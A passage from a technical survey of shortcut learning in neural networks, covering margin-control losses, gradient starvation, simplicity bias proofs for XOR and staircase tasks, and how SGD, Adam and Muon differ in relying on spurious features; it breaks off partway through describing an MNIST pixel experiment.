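| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| SD | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
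| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

Every margin-control loss beat cross-entropy in all six comparisons. Their advantage over the two-stage methods appears mostly when the groups are unlabelled, as is usual in practice. Margin control is also faster, taking about 20 minutes per pass through CelebA, compared with 80 for Just Train Twice and 180 for Correct-n-Contrast.

However, equal margins may not explain the whole improvement. Each figure averages only two runs, and the first CelebA result for ERM has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The new losses also had more settings to tune. For images, SD and marg-log had 12 pairs of output targets for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, while ERM had none. These targets differ between the two classes because over 75% of each dataset belongs to one class, so part of the gain could come from handling that imbalance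 better.

CelebA is also an imperfect example of case B. When Puli and colleagues used σ-damp on a version with equal group sizes, worst-group accuracy was 89%, and many of the remaining errors were on photos of blond people that the dataset wrongly labels as not blond.

### Large learning rates and weight decay

Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay on CelebA. With ordinary cross-entropy, worst-group accuracy exceeded 60% for only two of them. It exceeded 70% for all eight with every margin-control loss, although the researchers retuned each loss's other settings for each combination.

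Their explanation is that large values of both make training unstable, which stops the margins from growing. The best ERM model came from the 13th pass of a run with the larger learning rate. Its training loss was about 0.4 both on examples where the shortcut worked and on examples where it failed. For a single example, a loss of 0.4 corresponds to a margin of only about 0.7. In a run with a smaller learning rate, the loss was higher on the examples where the shortcut failed, and worst-group accuracy was 20 points lower.

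These curves fit the explanation but don't test it, because changing the learning rate and weight decay changes more than the margins. They show that ERM with early stopping can end far from the near-zero loss that the max-margin theory describes. Weight decay made results worse in the linear task, so its benefit on CelebA doesn't hold for every task.

### The gradient starvation account

Spectral decoupling came from a different theory of the same failure, which Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues proposed in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They argue that a feature learned early leaves too little gradient for learning the others. Under cross-entropy, an example's gradient is proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so once one feature classifies an example confidently, that example contributes almost nothing to learning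 the rest.

Their formal definition concerns the end of training. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the data and $z_j^*$ the trained model's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens the model's use of the other. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the two overlap slightly in the examples. The proof is for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models in their weights, trained with cross-entropy and a small weight penalty.

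"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" gives a simple demonstration with a network trained on two classes of points in the plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a switch to Adam did not change this. Spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on weights with one on outputs, produced a curved boundary that used both positions.

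Pezeshki and colleagues also reported large gains from SD on CelebA and ColoredMNIST. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% with ERM to 83.2%. Puli and colleagues later found a similar 81.4% for SD, but their better-tuned ERM baseline reached 72.8%, so the gain was about 9 points instead of 43. On ColoredMNIST, test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 67.1% of IRM, which needs separate environments. Pezeshki and colleagues used the test environment to choose the settings for all these ColoredMNIST results, so the results don't show how well the methods would do if the settings had to be chosen without such data.

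ColoredMNIST also belongs to case A, and SD still learned the colour. On blank coloured images with the correlation reversed, ERM and SD were both right only 9.4% of the time, but SD's predictions were much less confident, so shape could override colour when a digit was present. However, SD lowered training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%.

Puli and colleagues object that the theory can't explain why SD works on their linear task. The starvation proof assumes that different examples are nearly perpendicular. But in the linear task, two examples with the same label and shortcut value have an inner product of about 101 before noise, 100 of which comes from the shortcut. SD still reaches 100% test accuracy, and they attribute this to its tendency to equalise margins.

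This is a good objection to the theorem, but much of the account doesn't depend on the assumption that the overlaps are small. Pezeshki and colleagues derive the decoupling effect of their penalty without it. The informal argument, that examples the model already classifies confidently stop contributing to the gradient, doesn't need it either. The same property of cross-entropy leads to the max-margin result, so the two theories are closer than the dispute suggests. Both predict that limiting the outputs should help, so we can't use the success of SD to choose between them.

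### A max-margin solver without gradients

Puli's theorem is about the max-margin solution, however someone finds it. Standard methods for support vector machines can compute that solution by quadratic programming, without gradient descent on cross-entropy and its slow logarithmic convergence. Under the theorem's conditions, the resulting model would still rely more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier proof that minimising a loss such as cross-entropy plus a vanishingly small penalty on the squared norm of the weights also leads to the max-margin direction, whatever the optimiser.

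The margin-control remedies keep gradient training but change the loss. So in case B, gradient descent is one way to reach a harmful solution when the loss is cross-entropy, but it can reach a good one with a different loss.

It is less certain how far the max-margin theory explains the networks that Puli and colleagues trained on real datasets, partly because they used Adam or its close variant AdamW. On a small linear dataset, Soudry and colleagues found that plain gradient descent approached the max-margin solution defined by the squared norm, but Adam did not, even after two million passes. Puli and colleagues, however, cite later proofs that Adam has a similar max-margin tendency.

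## Why gradient descent learns simple features first

The max-margin results describe where a linear model ends up after very long training. A network with hidden layers can also learn features that no weighted sum of the inputs can represent, such as whether two inputs differ, but gradient descent usually takes longer to learn them. Researchers call this tendency to learn simple features first *simplicity bias*. They also use the term for a stronger claim, that the finished model relies more on simple features than on complex ones that fit the data just as well. That claim needs separate evidence, because a feature that a network learns first can lose its influence later.

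### Where the head start comes from

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a task with one simple feature and one complex one. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, $y = -x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when they differ and $-1$ when they match. The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, which form the minority group. The other $d-3$ numbers are random noise. The task belongs to case B, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ together always determine the label.

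In a linear model that starts from zero, the first step for each weight depends on the average product of its input and the label, as in the two-number bird task. For $x_3$ this average is $1-2\lambda$, or 0.8 when $\lambda = 0.1$. For $x_1$ it is zero, because $y x_1 = -x_2$ and $x_2$ is positive as often as negative, and for $x_2$ it is zero for the same reason. Neither of these two inputs predicts the label without the other, so a linear model gets no signal from them at any point in training.

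A network with a hidden layer does get a signal, but a weak one. The network in this study has $p$ hidden neurons and computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x), \qquad \sigma(u) = \max(0, u).$$

The function $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which makes a neuron inactive whenever its weighted sum is negative. All the weights start small, so the output is close to zero and every example has about the same influence on the first step. For a neuron with output weight $a$, that step changes the weight on $x_i$ by $\eta a$ times the average of $y x_i$, counting examples on which the neuron is inactive as zero.

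A randomly initialised neuron is active on about half of all inputs, so its weight on $x_3$ changes by about $\eta a(\tfrac12 - \lambda)$. The average for $x_1$ is not quite zero, because the neuron's small random weight on $x_2$ makes it active slightly more often for one value of $x_2$ than for the other. This average is typically about $0.4/\sqrt d$ in size. With $d = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight on the shortcut changes by $0.4\,\eta a$ and the weight on an input to XOR by about $0.04\,\eta a$. The imbalance grows as the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ grow, so XOR learning starts much more slowly than shortcut learning but speeds up.

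### A proof that the shortcut can win

LaBonte and Muthukumar follow this network through training with SGD on cross-entropy. Both layers learn, and every minibatch consists of new examples, so the network can't memorise anything. They divide training into three phases.

**Phase Ia** lasts only about $\sqrt{\log d / d}\,/\eta$ steps. At the start, some neurons' weight on $x_3$ has the opposite sign to their output weight, so they work against the shortcut. These weights start small relative to the gradient, which soon reverses their sign. By the end of the phase, every neuron contributes to the output in the direction of $x_3$.

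**Phase Ib** lasts about $\log\log d\,/\eta$ steps. If $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is a neuron's weight on the shortcut and $\theta$ is the size of the starting weights, then each step increases $|w_{\mathrm{sp}}|$ by an amount proportional to

$$\eta\,\big(|w_{\mathrm{sp}}| + \theta\big).$$

The weight therefore grows exponentially. The part of the neuron that detects XOR can grow at a similar percentage rate, but its fixed term is smaller than $\theta$ by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$. At the end of this phase, the network's prediction is $x_3$ for nearly all inputs.

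**Phase II** takes up most of the training. Nearly all majority examples now have a margin close to some positive value $\bar\gamma$, and nearly all minority examples have a margin close to $-\bar\gamma$. The change in the shortcut weight is proportional to

$$\eta\, w_{\mathrm{sp}}\big(1 - \lambda - \psi(\bar\gamma)\big), \qquad \psi(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The majority examples increase the weight and the minority examples reduce it. As $\bar\gamma$ grows, the majority examples lose influence, as in the gradient starvation account. This slows the growth of the shortcut, but it also slows XOR learning, because the network learns XOR from the majority examples too. The minority examples keep their influence, but there are too few of them to compensate.

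The theorem gives the accuracy at the end of this process. With probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$ for a large constant $C$,

$$\text{majority accuracy} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{minority accuracy} \le d^{-C}.$$

As $d$ grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy tends to 0. This happens even though a perfect rule exists and training lasts about as long as in an earlier proof by Margalit Glasgow, which shows that the same kind of network learns XOR when there is no shortcut.

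One important limit of the result is that the minority share must shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. $1/\log d$ falls slowly, from 0.22 at $d = 100$ to 0.07 at a million. Because the condition describes a trend, we can't check it for a single dataset such as Waterbirds, where the minority share is about 5%. The proof needs this condition only in Phase II, and the head start in Phase I occurs for any fixed minority share below one half.

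The theorem is also limited to a particular length of training. LaBonte and Muthukumar write that the shortcut "inevitably dominates", but they don't prove that it would still dominate after much longer training.

### When the stable feature catches up

If the minority share stays fixed, the shortcut weight stops growing once $\psi(\bar\gamma) = 1-\lambda$, which happens at a margin of

$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

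At this point the network's confidence in the shortcut matches how often the shortcut is right. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the margin is 2.2, or 90% confidence. The majority examples still have some influence at that margin, so the network can keep learning XOR.

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with $d = 100$ and a large enough minority share, several neurons began to detect XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. The neurons divided into two sets, one for each feature, and the network kept some weight on the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar call the evidence preliminary because the only theory for this case models a single idealised neuron and leaves out several smaller effects.

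Qiu, Kuang and Goel had already found the same thing in broader experiments in *Complexity Matters* (2024). They also trained two-layer networks on fresh examples with SGD, but varied how complex each feature was. In one family of tasks, both the stable feature and the shortcut are *parities*, products of several $\pm1$ inputs. XOR is a parity of two inputs, up to its sign. At the start of training, each additional input in the product shrinks the gradient by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the total number of inputs.

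The simpler the shortcut, the longer the network took to learn the stable feature almost perfectly, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the stable feature slowed learning. The strength of the shortcut's correlation with the label made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay rose sharply. But the network eventually learned the stable feature perfectly even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time.

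Part of the delay follows from a short calculation. Suppose one part of the network has learned the shortcut with the ideal confidence, and the rest has learned nothing yet. A majority example then has a gradient factor of $\lambda$ and a minority example has one of $1-\lambda$, where both would be ½ without the shortcut. Averaging over the two groups gives $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, so the gradient for the stable feature is

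$$\frac{2\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1/2} = 4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

times what it would be without the shortcut. This factor is still 0.64 when the shortcut is right 80% of the time but only 0.04 at 99%, which fits the late, sharp rise in the delay.

The table compares it with the catch-up time from LaBonte and Muthukumar's one-neuron formula. The times are in units of $1/\eta$ steps, for a neuron whose XOR weight starts at 0.001 after the shortcut has levelled off.

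| Minority share $\lambda$ | Gradient factor (Qiu and colleagues) | Catch-up time (LaBonte and Muthukumar) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 18 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 27 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 571 |

The catch-up time rises more slowly than the gradient factor falls because both features share an output weight in the one-neuron model, so a strong shortcut also makes the neuron's other weights learn faster. In both calculations, the stable feature catches up for any fixed minority share, but it takes a very long time when exceptions are rare.

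### What remains of the shortcut

A network can keep a shortcut after it learns the stable feature. Qiu and colleagues found that when the shortcut was strongly correlated with the label, networks kept the neurons that detect it, along with their output weights, even after long training with a penalty on large weights. When the shortcut matched the label only about 60% of the time, it faded as the network learned the stable feature.

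Suppose the stable feature contributes $\gamma_c$ to every margin, while the shortcut adds $\gamma_s$ for majority examples and subtracts it for minority ones. If $\gamma_c$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 5%, the loss is lowest at $\gamma_s = 2.9$. As $\gamma_c$ grows, the best value of $\gamma_s$ falls, but only to half that, about 1.5. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a limit of $\tfrac12\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, not zero as Qiu and colleagues write. The background weight in the two-number bird task levelled off at 1.5 for the same reason.

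The network classifies minority examples correctly once $\gamma_c$ exceeds $\gamma_s$. After that, the shortcut affects its confidence but not its decisions, at least in this simple model. A network can therefore contain a strong shortcut and still have high worst-group accuracy. This also helps explain why retraining only the last layer can work.

### Features that networks learn together

The order of learning matters for methods for finding minority examples without group labels. Yang and colleagues (2024) proved, for a simplified model with squared error, that SGD learns spurious features early, and they described when the majority and minority groups become separable. Their method, SPARE, uses this early separation to infer the groups. Just Train Twice also depends on stopping its first network early.

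Qiu and colleagues tested both methods on data where the learning phases overlap. They used *staircase* functions, which are based on the sign of a sum such as

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \cdots.$$

A network learns a staircase function gradually, because each term it learns makes the next one easier to learn. When the shortcut was a staircase of 7 inputs and the stable feature was a staircase of 14, the network learned parts of both at the same time.

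Both methods identified the minority examples well in the parity task, where the shortcut was much simpler than the stable feature. In the staircase task and a harder image task, the overlap between the inferred and true minority groups stayed below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and giving more weight to the inferred group didn't improve worst-group accuracy. So separating the groups early in training depends on a large gap in complexity between the two features, which Qiu and colleagues argue is a peculiarity of the popular benchmarks.

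Even when there is such a gap, Just Train Twice needs its first network to complete Phase I because, as LaBonte and Muthukumar point out, the network's earlier mistakes may have little to do with the minority group.

### When the stable feature never catches up

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a much more extreme preference. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. A *linear* feature needs one piece, since a single threshold separates positive from negative examples. In a *5-slab* feature, the two classes alternate across five intervals, so a classifier needs four pieces.

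One of their datasets combines a single linear feature with 49 five-slab features, and each feature determines the label perfectly. To see which features a trained network used, they randomised the values of some features across examples, which breaks their link with the label. The score below measures how well the network's outputs still separate the two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

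| Dataset | Simple feature randomised | All complex features randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and 5-slab features | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab and 7-slab features | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

The fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks depended entirely on the simplest feature in the artificial data. So did four standard image networks on the last dataset, whose images show a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Increasing the number of complex features to 249 made no difference. The networks could have learned the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of artificial examples once the simple feature was removed. One of the image networks also reached 95.4% accuracy on the car and truck photographs alone.

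Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for data with a linear feature, a 3-slab feature and random noise. The 3-slab feature is 0 for every negative example and $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability for positive ones, so its average product with the label is zero, as with the inputs to XOR. After a fixed number of steps, a one-hidden-layer network has large weights on the linear feature, while its weights on the 3-slab feature are smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$. The proof uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, which is zero once the margin $m$ reaches 1. The linear feature alone brings the margin close to 1, so little loss is left to reduce.

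In these datasets, the simple feature always matches the label, so the minority share and the gradient factor $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ are both zero. The network can classify every training example correctly without the complex features, which makes it much harder for those features to catch up than in Qiu and colleagues' tasks. Shah and colleagues also stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a margin of about 4.6 on a typical example. Their results therefore don't rule out slow changes afterwards.

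Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They added noise to the linear feature so that it could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each of several 7-slab features still predicted it perfectly. A network that used any of the 7-slab features could have reached 100% accuracy. Instead, fully connected networks of six sizes reached 94.0% to 94.9% on new data, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay. When the researchers randomised the linear feature, accuracy fell to 50%.

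These networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training set, which suggests that they had memorised most of the examples that the linear feature got wrong. Once a network has memorised an exception, that example contributes little to the gradient and so does little to make the network learn a complex feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's networks and those in Qiu and colleagues' main experiments were trained on new examples at every step, so they could get the exceptions right only by learning the stable feature. Qiu and colleagues also found that the delay led to worse final performance when the dataset was limited.

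A network can eventually learn a stable feature if exceptions keep appearing and training lasts long enough, but it may never do so if it can memorise a fixed set of exceptions. Waterbirds is closer to the second case, because the network trains repeatedly on the same few images of waterbirds on land. However, people often start from a pretrained network, which may already detect bird shapes well, and the proofs for randomly initialised networks don't cover that case.

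### Features that are easy to extract

Simplicity is only one reason a network might learn a feature quickly. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. Enlarging a feature can make it more available. In a linear model, multiplying a feature by 64 makes its early influence on the output grow about 4,096 times as fast, because both the gradient and the effect of each unit of weight are 64 times as large.

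In Hermann and colleagues' main experiments, the inputs contain two features, both in linear form. The stable feature predicts the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut predicts it no more often. Because the shortcut carries some extra information, as in case A, they define bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it.

Deep networks preferred the larger feature when both were equally predictive. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the other feature, they relied on it too much even if it predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Linear models had little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh neurons was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more.

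The result for linear models differs from the one in Puli and colleagues' task, where a linear model relied on a shortcut ten times as large as the stable feature. The loss and the noise probably explain the difference. Puli and colleagues' task combined cross-entropy with hundreds of noise inputs, whereas Hermann and colleagues used squared error, with 3,200 examples and only two underlying features. In Hermann and colleagues' setting, the best linear fit doesn't depend on the scale of the features, because a smaller weight can compensate for a larger input. A linear model can therefore learn the larger feature first without relying on it too much at the end.

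Their theory for ReLU networks gives a simple condition. Let $a_i$ be the size of feature $i$, and let $\mu_i$ be a number that rises with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2.$$

A shortcut that is right 85% of the time therefore outweighs a feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as large. But the analysis assumes extremely wide networks and uses a quadratic approximation for part of the ReLU calculation. The difference in sensitivity also appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure used, so the theory gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

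Similar effects appear in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The more of the image the circle filled, the more the network relied on it. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even if it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, they kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than the best classifier's would have. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background or turning the background grey all made the network rely more on the bird.

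These changes also affected a pretrained ResNet50 in which only the final layer was trained, although pretraining reduced the reliance on the background. Simplicity bias, in the sense of a preference for linear features over XOR, may therefore play only a minor part in Waterbirds. The forest or lake in the background fills most of the picture, and that alone could lead the network to learn it earlier.

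### Whether the cause is specific to SGD

Most of this work uses SGD without comparing it with other optimisers. Hermann and colleagues used SGD for the artificial vectors and Adam for the images, so their results don't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the data. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof suggests that the randomness of SGD isn't needed for the shortcut's head start. The proof requires minibatches so large that each gradient is close to the average over all possible data, and the head start is already present in that average. It doesn't cover Adam, whose rescaled steps could change the size of that head start.

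Shah and colleagues trained networks on two of their artificial datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp (which, like Adam, rescales the steps), combining each optimiser with four activation functions. In all 24 cases, the score with the simple feature randomised was between 0.495 and 0.502, so every network relied on that feature alone. Dropout, penalties on large weights and different scales of random starting weights didn't change this for SGD. These results show that simplicity bias isn't unique to SGD, but smaller differences between the optimisers wouldn't show up on datasets where all of them fail completely.

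Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that the randomness of SGD helps networks rely less on shortcuts. On images of coloured digits, their network learned the colour quickly and the digit later, and smaller minibatches reduced its reliance on colour. Their theory also predicts that gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut, while minibatch SGD favours the stable feature. This doesn't contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose very large minibatches remove most of the randomness. The theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features and that training examples behave like players in an evolutionary game. The batch-size experiment is more direct evidence than the theory, but it used a simple image task.

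All the optimisers in these comparisons follow gradients, so the experiments can't show whether a search without gradients would also favour simple features. It might, if most of the weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions.

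## What changes when SGD is replaced by Adam or Muon

Shah and colleagues saw no difference between SGD, Adam and RMSProp. Newer experiments on less extreme data do show differences, sometimes in SGD's favour and sometimes against it. Some also test Muon, a recent optimiser designed for weight matrices.

### Three update rules

Let $G$ be the gradient for one weight matrix $W$. SGD changes $W$ by $-\eta G$, so a weight with a gradient ten times as large moves ten times as far.

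Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. It then divides the first by the root of the second, separately for each weight:

$$M \leftarrow \beta_1 M + (1-\beta_1)G, \qquad V \leftarrow \beta_2 V + (1-\beta_2)G^2, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{M}{\sqrt{V}+\epsilon}.$$

This leaves out a small correction for the first steps. When successive gradients are similar, the ratio is close to $+1$ or $-1$, so every weight moves by about $\eta$, however small its gradient is. With no averaging and $\epsilon = 0$, the update depends only on the sign of each weight's gradient. Theorists often study this simpler version, called signGD.

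Muon works on whole matrices. Any matrix can be written as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, a sum of separate directions whose strengths are the *singular values* in $\Sigma$. Muon takes the averaged gradient $M$ and sets all its non-zero strengths to 1:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top.$$

Computing this exactly is slow, so the usual code approximates it with five rounds of a polynomial formula.

In the two-number bird task, signGD ignores the size of the gradient, so its first step gives the background and the shape equal weight, whereas the first step of gradient descent gave the background nine tenths as much weight as the shape. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights rise to 1.9 over 19 steps, when the model can't classify a waterbird on land. The weight on background then falls back to about 1.5, while the weight on shape keeps rising by 0.1 per step and reaches 8.4 after 84 steps. Gradient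 descent took 100,000 steps to reach that weight on shape. So signGD relies on the background more than gradient descent does at first, but much less soon afterwards. Muon would take steps in the same direction as gradient descent here, because with a single row of weights it can only change the length of the step.

### Three kinds of margin

When a linear model is trained on separable data, Adam and Muon tend to maximise a margin, as gradient descent does, but with a different measure of the size of the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proved this for Adam with two classes. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extended the result to many classes and to spectral descent, which is the exact form of Muon's update without momentum.

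| Optimiser | Step, without averaging | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $-\eta G$ | Root of the sum of squares (Frobenius norm) |
| Adam | $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(G)$ | Largest single weight (max-norm) |
| Muon, exact version | $-\eta\,UV^\top$ | Largest singular value (spectral norm) |

The choice of norm determines which features add the most to the margin for a given weight norm. Suppose the shortcut is one input of size 10 and the stable feature is spread over 64 inputs of size 1, and all of them agree with the label in training. Gradient descent makes each weight proportional to its input, so the shortcut contributes 100 units to the margin and the stable feature contributes 64. Under the max-norm, which is associated with Adam, raising a small weight to the level of the largest one doesn't increase the norm, so all the weights end up equal and the contributions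 are 10 and 64. If the shortcut then reverses, the gradient descent model is wrong and the max-norm model is right. If the shortcut is instead the feature spread over 64 inputs, only the model trained with Adam fails.

The spectral norm has a similar effect on directions within a matrix. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) gives an example with a single training input, a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. Gradient descent weights the two entries in the ratio 2 to 1, and exact Muon weights them equally.

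These limits depend on the implementation. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, given one example per step, converges to the same solution as gradient descent. The small constant $\epsilon$ also matters. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, Adam first moved towards the max-norm solution, then drifted towards that of gradient descent once the gradients became small relative to $\epsilon$. They consider that this takes unrealistically long to happen in training.

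Wu and colleagues prove that Muon with its usual approximation also ends at the gradient descent solution. The code divides the gradient by its norm plus a constant, $10^{-7}$ by default. When the gradient is far smaller than that constant, Muon just multiplies it by a fixed number, as gradient descent does. However, gradients of cross-entropy only become that small at margins above roughly 16. For inputs of length 1, the theorem for the version without momentum also requires a learning rate below about $10^{-9}$, many orders of magnitude smaller than people use, so it has little bearing on Muon at ordinary learning rates.

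### Tests in which Adam relies less on the shortcut

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, argue that Adam resists simplicity bias. In their artificial task, two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, help predict the label. A threshold on $x_1$ alone separates the classes fairly well, while $x_2$ is near zero for negative examples and clearly above or below zero for positive ones. Using $x_2$ therefore requires a nonlinear decision boundary, which the Bayes-optimal classifier has.

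They prove what a two-layer ReLU network learns with unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the margin. Under gradient descent with very small steps, every neuron ends up aligned with $x_1$, and the network predicts the sign of $x_1$. Under signGD, the neurons with positive output weights split into two groups, one for positive and one for negative $x_2$, and the network predicts the sign of

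$$3x_1 + |x_2|.$$

The gradient on $x_2$ is usually smaller than the gradient on $x_1$, but signGD takes equally large steps in both. In an experiment with 5,000 examples, 1,000 neurons and cross-entropy, Adam with momentum also learned a bent boundary. It improved test accuracy by only 0.32 percentage points, and by between 0.2 and 0.6 points in other versions of the experiment. Adam's boundary was less bent with minibatches of 50 than with the full dataset.

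The gap was much larger in a small image test. Vasudeva and colleagues put a 2×2 coloured patch in the corner of MNIST digits, red for zeros and green for ones and twos, and trained a two-layer network to a loss of 0.005. When they swapped the colours, accuracy was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD. The SGD network also agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network. They don't report how much these figures vary between runs.

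They also compared the optimisers on four standard datasets, fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet50 for images and the language model BERT for text. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is the presence of words such as "not". The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the spread over four runs.

| Dataset | SGD | Adam |
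|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

Vasudeva and colleagues describe Adam's worst-group accuracy as significantly better than SGD's, but on the two image datasets the differences are smaller than the spread. On those datasets, they tried four settings for Adam and took SGD's settings from earlier work. The gaps on text are too large to be noise, but on CivilComments SGD's average accuracy was also 11 points worse, so it may simply have trained BERT badly. MultiNLI is better evidence because the average accuracies differ by less than 2 points.

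In two further tests, Adam learned more of the stable feature but didn't always use it:

- **Digits above photographs.** They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit that matched the label 95% of the time above a car or truck that always did. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs, was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. After they retrained only the last layer on balanced data, it was 71.0% and 84.7%. When the digit matched 99% of the time, both networks scored close to zero before retraining.
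- **Staircase functions.** The stable feature was a staircase of 8 inputs, and the shortcut was a single input that was right 90% of the time. A small network trained on 10,000 examples scored 89.6% with SGD and 97.9% with Adam. With three other ways of setting the starting weights, the gap was between 1.7 and 3.1 points.

The difference in margins may not explain these results. Vasudeva and colleagues note that in a separable version of their artificial task, the straight boundary and the bent one each satisfy the conditions for a solution to both margin problems. Margin theory therefore can't predict which boundary a network will learn.

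### Flat minima and sharpness-aware minimisation

Another possible explanation concerns flatness. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) tries to find flat minima by computing the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta + r\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}\right).$$

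The radius $r$ sets how far away that point is. Each step needs two gradients, and any gradient-based optimiser can use the result.

Flatness doesn't account for Adam's advantage in these tests. Vasudeva and colleagues cite earlier findings that Adam tends to reach sharper minima than SGD, and that flatter minima sometimes perform worse when the data shift. SAM wouldn't remove the shortcut in the two-number bird task either. Late in training, the gradient points almost entirely along the weight on shape, so the nearby point where SAM computes its gradient differs only in that weight, and the weight on background still levels off at about 1.5. This calculation is for a linear model, and SAM could behave differently in a deep network, where changing one layer alters the effect of the others.

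### Tests in which SGD relies less on the shortcut

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that losing simplicity bias can also be harmful. They start from the theory of two-layer linear networks, which learn a set of separate components. Suppose the data contain a component of strength $s$ and both layers have the same small weight $u$ on it, so that the network's response is $u^2$. Under squared error, the weight changes at the rate

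$$\text{gradient descent: } \frac{du}{dt} = u\,(s-u^2), \qquad \text{spectral descent: } \frac{du}{dt} = 1 \ \text{ until } u^2 = s.$$

Under gradient descent, $u$ grows exponentially at rate $s$, so learning takes time proportional to $1/s$. Under spectral descent, it takes time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. If two components have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes about four times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger one. Spectral descent learns both at the same speed and finishes the weaker one in half the time the stronger one takes. SGD therefore learns components one by one, strongest first, while Muon learns them together.

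Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether this carries over to a nonlinear network by adding one bright pixel to every MNIST image, at a position that depended on the digit. During training, either the digit or the pixel was enough to predict the label. They trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers for ten passes through the data, then tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel pointed to a different digit.

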